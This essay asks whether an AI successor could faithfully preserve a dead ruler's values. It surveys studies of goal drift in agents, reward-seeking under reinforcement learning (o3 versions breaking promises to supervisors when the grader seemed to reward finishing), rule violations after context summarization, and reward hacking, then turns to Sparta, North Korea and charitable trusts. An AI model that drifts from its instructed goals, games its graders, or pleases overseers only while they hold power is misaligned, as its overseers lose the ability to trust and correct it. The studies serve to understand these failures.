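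In an April 2026 lecture, which University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarizes, Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner doesn't think this makes the models better judges. He asked whether anyone would want law students on the bench, and suggested that AI learns the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what moved the judges. A ruler's archive may have the same defect. If the founder pardoned people out of pity and gave legal reasons afterwards, a model trained on the archive would learn the legal reasons.

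However, models don't simply follow the letter of a rule. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave 115 people and four language models short cases about rules. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to keep unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a naughty monkey does the reverse. Both wording and purpose affected the judgments of the people and of every model. The researchers also wrote new cases, which couldn't have been in the models' training data. On these, people and all four models gave slightly less weight to the wording than they had on the published cases.

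The two findings are compatible. Nunes and colleagues stated each rule's purpose, so a model only had to notice that the wording conflicted with it. Sympathy for a defendant is usually not part of a rule's purpose, so a successor might handle the famine ship well and still show no mercy to the deserter. That would be a loss by Aristotle's standard too, because his equitable person tends to take less than their share even when the law is on their side. Digital minds would pose a further problem for the successor. The restaurant cases were easy because each rule's purpose settled them, but the purpose of protecting people doesn't settle how to count digital minds.

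Different models also interpret the same rule differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged whether AI replies complied with each of 56 written rules, and for many rules they often disagreed. Most tended to interpret the rules broadly, but this varied by model and by rule. If a founder left only a text, their choice of model would therefore also determine how the text was interpreted.

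The same model can also give different verdicts on the same case, depending on which other rules it is shown. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) had models judge a scenario under a single rule, both with that rule shown alone and with it shown alongside the other 56 in its set. When a verdict changed, it almost always became more lenient. Many of the large shifts were on style rules, such as being concise, but the models also became more lenient on a rule about preventing imminent real-world harm. A founder who added dozens of other rules to one about protecting the people might unintentionally make the AI enforce that rule less strictly.

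Engineers could make the model's verdicts consistent by always showing it every rule, but they would still have no evidence that the lenient reading was closer than the strict one to what the founder meant.

### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

A successor modeled on the founder has to avoid accidentally learning the values of later generations. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, point out that no prompt can remove a modern language model's knowledge of later events, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the Second World War. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a modern model didn't consistently imitate even the style of a period when given examples of its prose. Further training on period texts produced imitations that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

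Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch only on old texts. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained one on English texts published before 1931. They measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. The measured surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

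The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's answers described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but also included a warning that a spark could set Europe alight at any moment. They described 2026 as a world of railways, with steamships crossing from London to New York in ten days. An institution could correct these factual errors by briefing the model, but they suggest that a fixed AI would make similarly outdated assumptions about anything the briefing left out.

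It is hard to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on carefully filtered texts from 1700 to 1913. An early version could still explain that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation, probably because of text from the journal of the US House of Representatives. The filter had dated later volumes of the journal to 1789, the year the series began. Such leaks appeared for less than 1% of the later events tested, even by a lenient standard. But the model also knew little about its own period. After further training to answer questions, its best version gave the right year and some correct detail for only 6.2% of the earlier events.

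Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could also leak in and would be harder to notice. A wrong date is easy to check, but nobody has a list of the moral opinions a model from 1913 should hold. Officials could contaminate a founder's archive in the same way by adding notes or editing old speeches after the founder's death.

An uncontaminated archive would preserve the founder's prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a set of models trained on Polish texts from before 1918 and tests two of them with a period phrase, "the Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger one imitated a demographic report and invented contradictory population figures. Both drew on the same kind of prejudiced newspaper writing but produced different texts, so even an uncontaminated archive doesn't determine a single answer.

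Moral questions make this variation easier to see. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), researchers put 12 of them to the 1930 model so that volunteers could try to predict its verdicts and reasons. The researchers noted that a model may have a distribution over several positions on a question rather than a single one. They sampled its answers repeatedly and kept ones that were coherent, concise and possible to guess. This was sensible for an experiment, but in a government, whoever selected the answers would be helping to make the decision.

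None of these experiments shows whether a model of the past, given the relevant facts, would judge new cases as people of the time would have. Researchers could partly test this by training a model on what a group of authors wrote up to 1913 and comparing its answers with what the same authors wrote in the 1920s. But the authors would have lived through the First World War by then, so if the model's answers differed from their later writing, it would be hard to tell whether the model was wrong or the authors had changed their minds.

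### What a vote would settle

Defenders of fixed successors don't need every copy of the founder to give the same answer, because the copies can vote. Voting has good mathematical support if a right answer exists. Suppose each copy has a 52% chance of giving the founder's true answer, and the copies err independently. The majority of 1,001 copies would then be right about 90% of the time.

Critics reply that the same vote could come from copies that aren't tracking any answer. Suppose the patients get 70% of the votes from copies that read about the hospitals first, and the digital minds get 74% of the votes from copies that read about the digital minds first. If the institution briefs half the copies each way, the digital minds win with 52% of the vote. If it briefs 60% of them on the hospitals first, the digital minds get only 47.6% and lose. Adding copies would make the count more precise,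 but the result would still depend on how the institution divided the briefings.

Some judges and scholars have proposed that human courts use language models to find the ordinary meaning of a law's words, so that less depends on the judge's own choices. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that this would make judging more objective. Somebody still has to choose the model and the question, and somebody would also have to choose the briefings given to a fixed AI successor.

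Defenders have a good answer to part of this objection: a living founder's rulings also depended on chance. The hospitals might get the electricity because the health minister reached the founder's office before the energy minister, and nobody would say the founder hadn't decided.

A living founder's ruling on a new case doesn't have to match an earlier answer. The founder has the authority to choose, and choosing makes the founder's aims more definite, as Hart described. A dead founder can't make a new choice, so the AI copies need an answer that the founder's values already settled. *AGI and Lock-in* comes close to conceding this when it allows a central source to make "a judgment call" where it is genuinely unclear how the values apply, because that judgment is the central source's and not the founder's.

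The dispute therefore has different answers in different cases. If the copies let the famine ship sail no matter how the institution briefs them, the best explanation is that the founder's values settle the question. Agreement is weaker evidence when the copies are language models, because their answers can vary too little. In the experiment by Nunes and colleagues, two of the four models varied only about half as much as people did, even after the researchers had adjusted them to vary more. But if the verdict on the electricity changes with the order of the briefing, and nobody can show that one order is better, the critics are probably right that the founder's values don't contain an answer.

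The founder could order that the majority decide whenever copies of the AI disagree. The vote would follow the founder's instructions but, like a coin toss, would not reveal what the founder thought about copied minds. Posner would rather leave close legal cases to a person: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

The institution would also have to decide whether the vote binds later copies. If it doesn't, and the institution resets the copies, they could vote to move the electricity back the following year after reading a new set of briefings. If it does, later copies would have to follow a rule the founder never made. After a few centuries, most of the law on digital minds could consist of such precedents, even though nobody had changed the founder's stored values.

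## Whether an agent can keep learning without changing its goals

The agent in de Blanc's corridor example stored its goal separately from its model of the world. Translating the goal into a new model caused problems, but ordinary learning never changed the goal. A successor built this way could study economics for a thousand years without any risk of changing its ultimate goal.

Language models have no such division. Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that together determine each word it writes, and training adjusts many of them at once. The numbers that help a model forecast a harvest may also affect how it responds to a plea for mercy, so training it to forecast harvests could change that response too. Hanson had something like this in mind when he doubted that an AI's values would form a separate module. Some lessons may still change an AI's goals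 only slightly or not at all, and researchers have started to measure how much the goals change.

### Notes, retraining and resets

An institution can let a successor learn without changing its weights by letting it keep notes. For example, an AI that manages a power grid could note after a storm that transformers near the coast fail in salty wind, and software could show it that note before the next storm. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that kept notes on its results and on corrections it received afterwards. With one language model, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version limited to a fixed library. Its notes also helped other models, so a successor could pass its notes to a replacement.

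Even with frozen weights, however, an agent's behavior will change whenever its memory changes, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains. If the notebook came to include the line "deserters' appeals are usually fraudulent", the successor would probably become harsher with deserters, and an engineer who compared its weights with the original ones would find no difference.

Notes also don't improve the agent's underlying ability. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) calls this the frozen novice problem. The whole system may improve a great deal, but without the right note in its context, the model is no more competent than before. An AI that designs reactors would begin every project with the skills it had when it was frozen, plus a longer file of notes.

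Retraining lets the successor learn from experience, but it changes the same weights that encode the founder's values. Resetting the successor to a tested copy, as *AGI and Lock-in* recommends, removes both the drift and the learning since the last reset. An institution could use these methods for different jobs, but it would need to know how quickly the successor's goals drift under each.

### Drift during a single task

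A model's goals can seem to shift while its weights stay the same, because its behavior also depends on the text it is reading, including its own earlier replies. In a *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a fund's shares in a simulation. The instructions set a goal, such as keeping carbon emissions low. The models then received emails and news articles favoring a competing goal, such as profit, but no order to switch.

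The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1. A score of 0.2 means the share of the budget invested in the right companies was 20 percentage points lower than in a run without pressure. Over 30 simulated quarters, models whose instructions simply stated a profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that the stated goal was the model's only goal.

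Another version was harder because the model had to pursue profit until the fund reached a target and then return to cutting emissions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from that goal after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still held to it after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Claude never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept a few it should have sold.

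To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the model's earlier replies with repeated nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their past behavior more than forgetting a distant instruction. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

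Newer models did much better on the same task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over the fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted and run it for ten more quarters. Several continued its mistakes, and some identified the correct goal but still failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

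After 15 quarters, they also replaced a model's instructions with the opposite goal. Two of the models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently carried on as before. A successor that consults precedents might do the same. If earlier copies misjudged the first cases about digital minds, a new copy might follow their record even if its instructions began with the founder's exact words.

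The direction of drift can depend on what a model learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, had three models write code through a series of 12 tasks. In one setting, they told the model to skip a security check to save time, while comments in the code argued for the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the instruction in every run. It rarely drifted the other way, from security toward speed. Models don't always drift toward caution, though. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting privacy.

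A founder who added unusual rules to a commercial model might see the same thing happen. An order never to pardon rebel officers would conflict with everything the model had learned about mercy, and each sympathetic letter from a prisoner would add to the pressure to break the order. A merciful founder would have less trouble, because their rules would conflict less with what the model had learned.

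Long-running agents periodically summarize their history to save space, and sometimes a rule they were given is lost in the process. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the effect on rules such as "never email anyone outside the company". Seven models never broke a rule while they could see it, but after one round of summarizing they broke the rules 30% of the time. Chen then had the software put the exact wording back after every summary, which took about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero.

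Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules peculiar to an organization, but by only 6 for general norms that models already tend to follow because of their training, such as not disclosing private data. A founder's most distinctive wishes are more like the organization's rules. If they exist only as text, a summary can omit them, and the successor will then fall back on the values of whoever trained it.

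Repeating a goal's text can't prevent every kind of drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates commitment drift, in which the goal is absent from what the agent is reading, from binding drift, in which the goal is present but the agent loses track of what the goal refers to. Putting "protect the people" back into every summary would prevent commitment drift, but a grid manager could still gradually come to take "the people" to mean the customers listed in its billing system.

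### Change through training

An institution can usually undo drift within a task by restarting the AI with an empty context. It could prevent some drift by training the founder's values into the AI's weights, so that they aren't lost when the context is summarized, but later training can change them.

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores the model's attempts and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation from evolutionary biology to describe how this can spread a trait that nobody rewarded. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, T its average across all answers, and ω the factor by which a training step changes an answer's probability. Then

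ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs].

The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. The other term measures changes in how much of the trait a given answer has. It is zero for any trait observers can read directly from the answer, such as whether a ruling is harsh.

Suppose the successor trains on forecasting tax revenue, and half of its answers also recommend harsh collection. The grader scores only the forecasts and ignores the recommendations, but the harsh answers happen to contain slightly better forecasts. One training step makes each harsh answer 1.1 times as likely and each lenient answer 0.9 times as likely. The covariance between harshness and this multiplier is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so harsh answers rise from 50% to 55%. If every step favored them by the same ratio, they would reach 88% after ten steps.

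Soubki and colleagues observed this in a small model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with somebody's suggested answer, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 25% of the time or less, it did not learn this habit. Each question had four options, so following suggestions that were right half the time earned more reward than guessing. A successor rewarded for accurate harvest forecasts might learn to trust provincial governors in the same way, including those who lie.

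The equation accounts for changes between two versions of a model but doesn't predict them, and it covers only traits that someone thought to measure. Traits inside the network are even harder to measure, because training can shift the internal pattern that represents a trait. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the part of the network they were measuring, but they admit that this may be impractical in real training.

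A model can also learn to aim for the grader's approval itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents indicating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents indicating the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

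| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations, versions from later in the run also tended to side more with the grader. Their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

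This change may not happen in every model. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and reported that the effect did not appear. The o3 result is still more worrying for a founder, because a successor would probably need a great deal of training to run a country.

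Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI organizations, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study the hypothesis that one possible pressure, more varied training, makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

If a successor trains on 1,000 cases of ten kinds, a habit that suits only land disputes gets about 100 chances to earn a reward. With 100 kinds of case, it gets about ten. A habit of working out what the grader wants gets 1,000 chances either way. A habit of working out what the founder would have wanted also gets 1,000, and it earns the same reward whenever the grader judges as the founder would. When the grader makes a mistake, only the habit of working out what the grader wants earns the reward. A ruler faces an enormous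 variety of cases, and its graders will sometimes be wrong.

A successor that seeks approval could look perfectly loyal while the founder is alive and scoring its decisions. After the founder's death, it might seek the approval of whoever scored it next, such as a ministry. Højmark and colleagues point out that an AI which pleased its graders only to protect some other goal would have no reason to keep pleasing them once they had no power over it. Giving the successor control of the army would take that power away from its graders.

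The successor could score its own decisions instead, but the one relevant experiment is discouraging. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 training runs in which a small model chose its own rewards. Every run started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, yet the models ended up different. Some claimed humanlike feelings, one talked like a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a larger model might be more stable. But the results suggest that ten identical successors, each learning from its own verdicts, could eventually diverge.

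Engineers may be able to partly separate an agent's goals from its skills. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a monitor looked for cheating during training. When it found some, the training program sent the resulting changes to a separate set of weights, which the researchers later deleted. Deleting them could also remove cheating that the monitor had missed. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. Cheating on a coding task is also easier to recognize than an AI ruler becoming slightly less merciful, so a founder's engineers would first need a monitor that could tell when training was moving the AI away from the founder's values.

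### What it costs to forget

These experiments show that the goals of current models can change, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody could keep an AI's goals fixed. Most of the researchers were pressuring the models to see what would change, and the o3 run lacked the training meant to keep a model honest. Newer models resisted pressure that had shifted GPT-4o mini's goals, and Chen's remedy had almost no drawbacks. A dominant institution could test one update for a century and discard it if the results looked wrong, and nobody has run an experiment remotely like that.

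The institution's own tests could mislead it, though. If it trained 1,000 versions of the successor and kept the one that scored highest on loyalty, it would be selecting for high scores, and a disloyal AI that understood the test could also score high. In some of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model recognized that the conflict between users and grader was a test and sided with the users for that reason.

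A founder who doesn't trust any update can refuse them all and restart the same judge for every case. That protects the judge's values from experience, but the judge must relearn the world each time, and there is more to learn every year. If an adequate briefing needs one page for each year since the freeze, the judge must read 200 pages after two centuries and a million pages after a million years. It would read about digital minds as a novice who had never met one. This is a milder version of Miller's choice between a static AI and an adaptable one, because the judge can learn during a case but can't carry what it learned into the next.

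The institution could occasionally replace the judge with a retrained version that had passed every test. Each replacement would be a small succession, though probably a much safer one than handing power to a human heir.

The institution could instead keep the original judge and shorten the briefing. Chen's results suggest that the choice of summarizer would then matter a lot. One model, GLM-5.1, broke organizational rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries, but 53% of the time when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. Summarizing a million years of history well would require understanding the present, which the judge can't do without help. The summarizer would therefore have to be one of the systems that had kept learning, and the institution would need some other way to make sure that system's goals had not changed.

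## What happened when past founders bound their successors

Past founders depended on heirs, officials and trustees to work out what old instructions meant in a world the founder had never seen, much as a stored judge relies on other systems for its briefings. A loyal AI could do much better if founders mostly failed because these people were ambitious or careless, but it would only follow bad instructions for longer if the instructions were the problem.

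### Sparta's oath

Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, wanted his laws to last forever. According to Plutarch's *Life of Lycurgus*, he told the Spartans he had one more question for the god at Delphi, and had the kings, the elders and then the other citizens swear to keep the laws unchanged until he came back. The oracle approved of the laws. Lycurgus sent its answer home and starved himself to death so that the oath would never expire.

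In one version of the story, Lycurgus's friends burned his body at his request and scattered the ashes in the sea. He was afraid that if his remains reached Sparta, people would say he had come back and they were free to change the laws. He evidently expected them to look for loopholes. But his death also left no one who could release the Spartans from their oath if a law turned out badly.

Plutarch's claim that Sparta kept Lycurgus's laws for 500 years, with no changes by any of the next 14 kings, is hard to accept given his own account. The founding ordinance gave the assembly of citizens the final decision. Two later kings added a clause that let the kings and elders dismiss the assembly if they judged that it had adopted a "distorted" motion. The two kings persuaded the city that the god had authorized the clause. About 130 years after Lycurgus, the Spartans also created the ephors, magistrates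 who limited the kings' power. Plutarch thinks the ephors strengthened the constitution, which is presumably why he doesn't count them as a change.

An interpreter can also misread a founder without a selfish motive. Young Spartans sometimes went out at night with daggers and killed helots, the people Sparta had enslaved. Aristotle attributed this to Lycurgus, but Plutarch refused to because it didn't fit the mild and just man he had been describing.

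Modern historians have a more basic doubt, because much of what ancient writers report about Sparta seems to be later invention, and the Spartans credited Lycurgus with institutions of their own day. The founding ordinance may date from the seventh or sixth century BC and describe arrangements that already existed as if they were much older. The 500 years would then mostly measure how long people kept using Lycurgus's name. They could also use it to justify change. In the third century BC, King Cleomenes III killed most of the ephors, abolished their office, and presented this as a return to Lycurgus.

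Even if Sparta's laws lasted for centuries, they had stopped working by about 400 BC. Not long afterwards, Xenophon wrote in *Constitution of the Lacedaimonians* that he could not confidently say they were still unchanged. He wrote that Spartans had once been afraid to be found with gold, but some now boasted of having it, and that their leading men wanted to spend their lives governing foreign cities.

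Greed is part of the explanation, but Lycurgus had also written Sparta's laws for a city that kept to itself. He allowed only iron money, so bulky that a modest sum filled a storeroom, and no other Greeks would take it. He discouraged citizens from living abroad and drove out foreigners, because new doctrines would lead to new decisions. After Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BC, it had to pay for garrisons and fleets overseas, and it could not do so in iron. Even an honest guardian of the laws would have had to choose between the iron money and the empire. The general Lysander sent home gold and silver from the war. Plutarch blames him for ruining the laws but calls him personally incorruptible. By one account, the Spartans compromised by letting the state use the new money but making it punishable by death for private citizens to keep any.

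Lycurgus had partly foreseen this difficulty. He forbade written laws and relied on education to give each generation the right values. He left business contracts and other changeable matters to the judgment of the people he had educated. In modern terms, he tried to train the goals into the agents and let them revise the methods. But he couldn't keep their experience constant, and two decades as a great power seem to have changed what leading Spartans wanted.

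### The teachings of Kim Il Sung

North Korea's leaders had watched other communist governments fall and claimed that rule by one family solved the problem of succession, according to *Saving Socialism* (2026). When Kim Il Sung, the state's founder, died in July 1994, his son Kim Jong Il took over. State media declared the founder's physical life over but his political life eternal, the anthropologist Heonik Kwon writes in *North Korea’s New Legacy Politics* (E-International Relations). The government then adopted what it called legacy politics, ruling by Kim Il Sung's teachings. A new constitution in 1998 named him eternal president, so nobody else could hold the office.

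After Kim Jong Il died in 2011, he too received eternal titles. His heirs also edited the Ten Principles, the loyalty code North Koreans must follow. Daily NK's *NK Adds Kim Jong Il to ‘Ten Principles’* reported, citing a source in the country, that a rule to honor Kim Il Sung was changed to cover both men.

The living leader always decided what the teachings required. In March 2013, Kim Jong Un, the founder's grandson, told the party's central committee to follow his father's legacy unconditionally and without any divergence. In the same speech he announced a new policy of building nuclear weapons and the economy together. His father, Kim Jong Il, had put the army first, which did great harm to everyone else. Kim Jong Un nevertheless presented the new policy as his father's teaching and traced it to a speech his grandfather gave in 1962. Kwon writes that the party newspaper explained the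 change by saying Kim Jong Il had wanted it all along but circumstances had prevented it. This was very hard to disprove, because Kim Jong Il was dead and his son controlled the archive.

The teachings on nuclear weapons were even more adaptable. The World's *Denuclearized North Korea was Kim Jong Il's 'dying wish,' says diplomat* (2016) reports that a vice foreign minister told Chinese officials that ridding the peninsula of nuclear weapons had been the dying wish of both late leaders. Daily NK's *The nuclear legacies of Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il* reports that a government spokesman called it their legacy in July 2016, and that eighteen months later Kim Jong Un announced he had fulfilled the great leaders' wish for the strongest possible national defense. These last two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because North Korea has often used "denuclearization of the peninsula"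 to include the removal of any American nuclear threat. But they allowed officials to cite the late leaders in support of either disarmament or a military buildup.

Reunification with the South is a better test, because the founder's view was never in doubt. He fought a war for it, and earlier constitutions credited him with making it the nation's supreme task. Kim Jong Un declared the two Koreas separate and hostile states in late 2023, and the next month the government demolished Pyongyang's Arch of Reunification. Connor (2026) reported in *North Korea drops reunification goal from constitution* that the government had removed the goal from the constitution by 2026. According to Jung (2026), in *North Korea erases goal of unification from party charter*, the party had also removed it from its charter and cut back references to the earlier leaders' legacy.

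The founder's own status has now shrunk too. North Korea's parliament unanimously adopted a revised constitution in March 2026. The revision dropped both the label "Kim Il Sung-Kim Jong Il Constitution" and the clause calling Kim Il Sung the founder of socialist Korea, according to Financial News' *North Korea scraps references to Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il* (2026). The new preamble mentions no eternal president or eternal leaders and requires officials to run all state affairs according to "the leader's ideas and intentions". 38 North's *Consolidating Kim’s Rule* (2026) takes "the leader" to mean Kim Jong Un. The government itself put the text online in November, according to Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026).

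The state's sole guiding principle is still "Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism" in Pyongyang Examiner's translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*. So the doctrine keeps the founder's name even though his grandson has dropped one of its main goals.

In North Korea, the heir's freedom to interpret Kim Il Sung did more damage than any rigidity in the founder's words. Kim left so many speeches that an heir could find support for almost anything, and nobody else in the country could safely propose a different reading. It is less clear whether Kim would have minded. He chose to pass power to his son, and he may have cared more about his family's rule than about any policy. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, in an overview of regimes that might last indefinitely, counts the Kim dynasty as having survived for 76 years. That is an impressive record of holding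 power, but it is little evidence of how long the founder's values lasted.

### Charities and the courts above them

North Koreans have no neutral party to tell them whether an heir has interpreted the founder correctly, but courts play that role for charitable trusts. These trusts can last forever in England and the United States, so judges there have had centuries of practice with instructions that no longer suit the circumstances.

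The main tool courts use to change the terms of a charitable gift is cy-près, from an old French legal phrase meaning "as near as possible". When a gift's purpose becomes impossible or illegal, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose. Traditionally, it must first find that the donor wanted to do good more generally, not only in the one way named. Many American states now also allow a change when the purpose has become impracticable or wasteful. English law goes further and allows a change when the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money.

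To redirect a gift to a purpose "as near as possible" to the original, a court has to judge how close one purpose is to another. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery in the United States. By the time the highest court in Massachusetts decided the case in 1867, slavery there was illegal, so the court redirected the money to educating freed people in the South. But slavery was still legal in Cuba and Brazil, and the money could have paid for campaigns against it there. The court chose to help the people Jackson had wanted to help, but with different work from what he had wanted done. Even a judge with no interest in the outcome had to decide whether the people or the work mattered more, much as de Blanc's agent had to find the third square in a longer corridor.

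**Girard College.** Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to the city, much of it for a boarding school for poor white male orphans. Pennsylvania's courts soon ruled that a boy whose father was dead counted as an orphan even if his mother was alive. The word "white" needed no interpretation, and in the 1950s the school's city-appointed trustees turned away Black applicants.

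The US Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the trustees were an arm of the state and that their refusal to admit Black applicants was unconstitutional. A Philadelphia court responded by replacing them with private trustees, who continued the exclusion. A federal appeals court ended it in 1968. The first Black pupils arrived that September, and the first girls in 1984.

Cy-près, which lets a court change a charitable trust when its terms become impossible to carry out, would have done little to help the Black applicants, because the school could still teach only white boys. Girard's instruction was clear, his trustees obeyed it, and a local court worked to protect it, but it failed because the Constitution forbade it.

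Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent it on paintings by Renoir, Cézanne, Matisse and others. He hung them in careful arrangements in a gallery in Merion, just outside Philadelphia, and ran the place as a school, the Barnes Foundation. His terms required that the pictures stay exactly where they were after he and his wife died, with no loans or sales. He also restricted the endowment to safe bonds, which lost much of their value to inflation. Later trustees spent heavily on lawsuits, and by 2002 the foundation was running out of money.

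The trustees asked a court for permission to move the collection to the center of Philadelphia, where three large charities had offered to help raise the money. A judge agreed in 2004, relying on deviation, a doctrine related to cy-près that lets a court change how a trust operates to save its purpose. The new building opened in 2012, with rooms that reproduce the old galleries and every picture in its old position relative to the others.

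The gallery kept Barnes's arrangements but left Merion. He might have accepted this, or he might have preferred to see the gallery close. Both explanations for failure apply here, since his own rule about bonds helped to bankrupt the foundation, and the people who gained most from the move were the sort he had built in Merion to avoid.

**The Buck Trust.** Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left shares in an oil company, worth roughly $10 million, to help the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, California. A larger oil company bought the firm in 1979, and by the mid-1980s the trust was worth several hundred million dollars. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the trust, also served four other counties with far more poverty, and it asked a court to let it spend some of the money there. It argued that Buck could not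 have foreseen such a sum and would have wanted to share it.

Marin's officials fought the request. The foundation eventually gave up and resigned as trustee, and in 1986 the judge refused to change the terms because spending the money in Marin was neither impossible nor impracticable. The judge would not use cy-près to move money just because it would do more good elsewhere. Part of the trust did go to projects that met the geographic limit by being based in Marin but could benefit people anywhere, including what is now the Buck Institute for Research on Aging.

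Buck's wishes remain uncertain. She named both the needy and the county, and at the time she had no reason to rank them. The foundation had an interest in a wider territory and Marin in a narrow one, but even if both had been selfless, somebody would still have had to rank the needy and the county for her.

### What Turgot and Mill thought founders could not know

In a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*, the economist Anne Robert Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, argued that permanent foundations were bound to go wrong because a founder's enthusiasm dies with the founder. He thought a foundation's administrators would treat it as their livelihood, and after a few generations might do little more than collect the income.

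Turgot also argued that even a wise founder with devoted staff would fail, because nobody can know what a society will need centuries later. Europe still had many leper hospitals long after leprosy had become rare. He added that some gifts do harm the founder never sees, as when free support draws people away from work. He concluded that governments may convert or abolish old foundations. He preferred raising money by subscription, which stops when donors no longer find the cause useful.

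A loyal AI would fully answer the complaint about enthusiasm, since its own would not fade. It might also answer much of the rest. If the founder's goal was to help the sick, the AI could close the leper hospital and open one for smallpox. But some founders have narrower goals. A founder whose brother died of leprosy might have cared about lepers in particular, and would rather have paid to treat lepers abroad.

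John Stuart Mill agreed that no founder sees far enough ahead to deserve obedience forever. In essays of 1833 and 1869, he argued that the state should respect a donor's instructions for a limited period and then be free to redirect the money. He favored a longer period than Turgot did because an eccentric endowment can support an unpopular idea or an untried kind of school that neither the market nor most voters would pay for, and some of these experiments turn out to be valuable.

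Mill's reason for patience with a strange school doesn't extend to a ruler, because parents can send their children to another school, but everyone in the country has to live under a fixed successor that governs it. If that successor also controls the alternatives, nobody can find out whether something else would have worked better.

### What a loyal AI would change

80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could solve the succession problem by leaving power to a fixed AI successor. If Kim Il Sung had been able to do this, the AI would have had no reason to invent a 1962 origin for its own policies or to replace his name with its own. It probably would not have given up reunification either. North Korea is therefore the case where a loyal successor would have made the most difference.

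A loyal trustee would have made much less difference in California, because devotion to all of a founder's instructions doesn't help much when they conflict. Beryl Buck's trustee would have had no territory to defend, but would still have had to choose between the needy and the county. At the Barnes, a loyal trustee in 2002 could have moved the pictures, sold some of them, or stayed in Merion until the money ran out. The first two options broke Barnes's terms, and the third might have ended the school that the terms were supposed to protect.

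A stored copy of the founder would have helped with only some of these choices. Barnes had strong opinions about Philadelphia and would probably have answered at once, but Buck might have had to decide for the first time. Even a firm answer could be wrong if engineers who admired the founder had left something out of the copy, a more innocent version of Plutarch's mistake.

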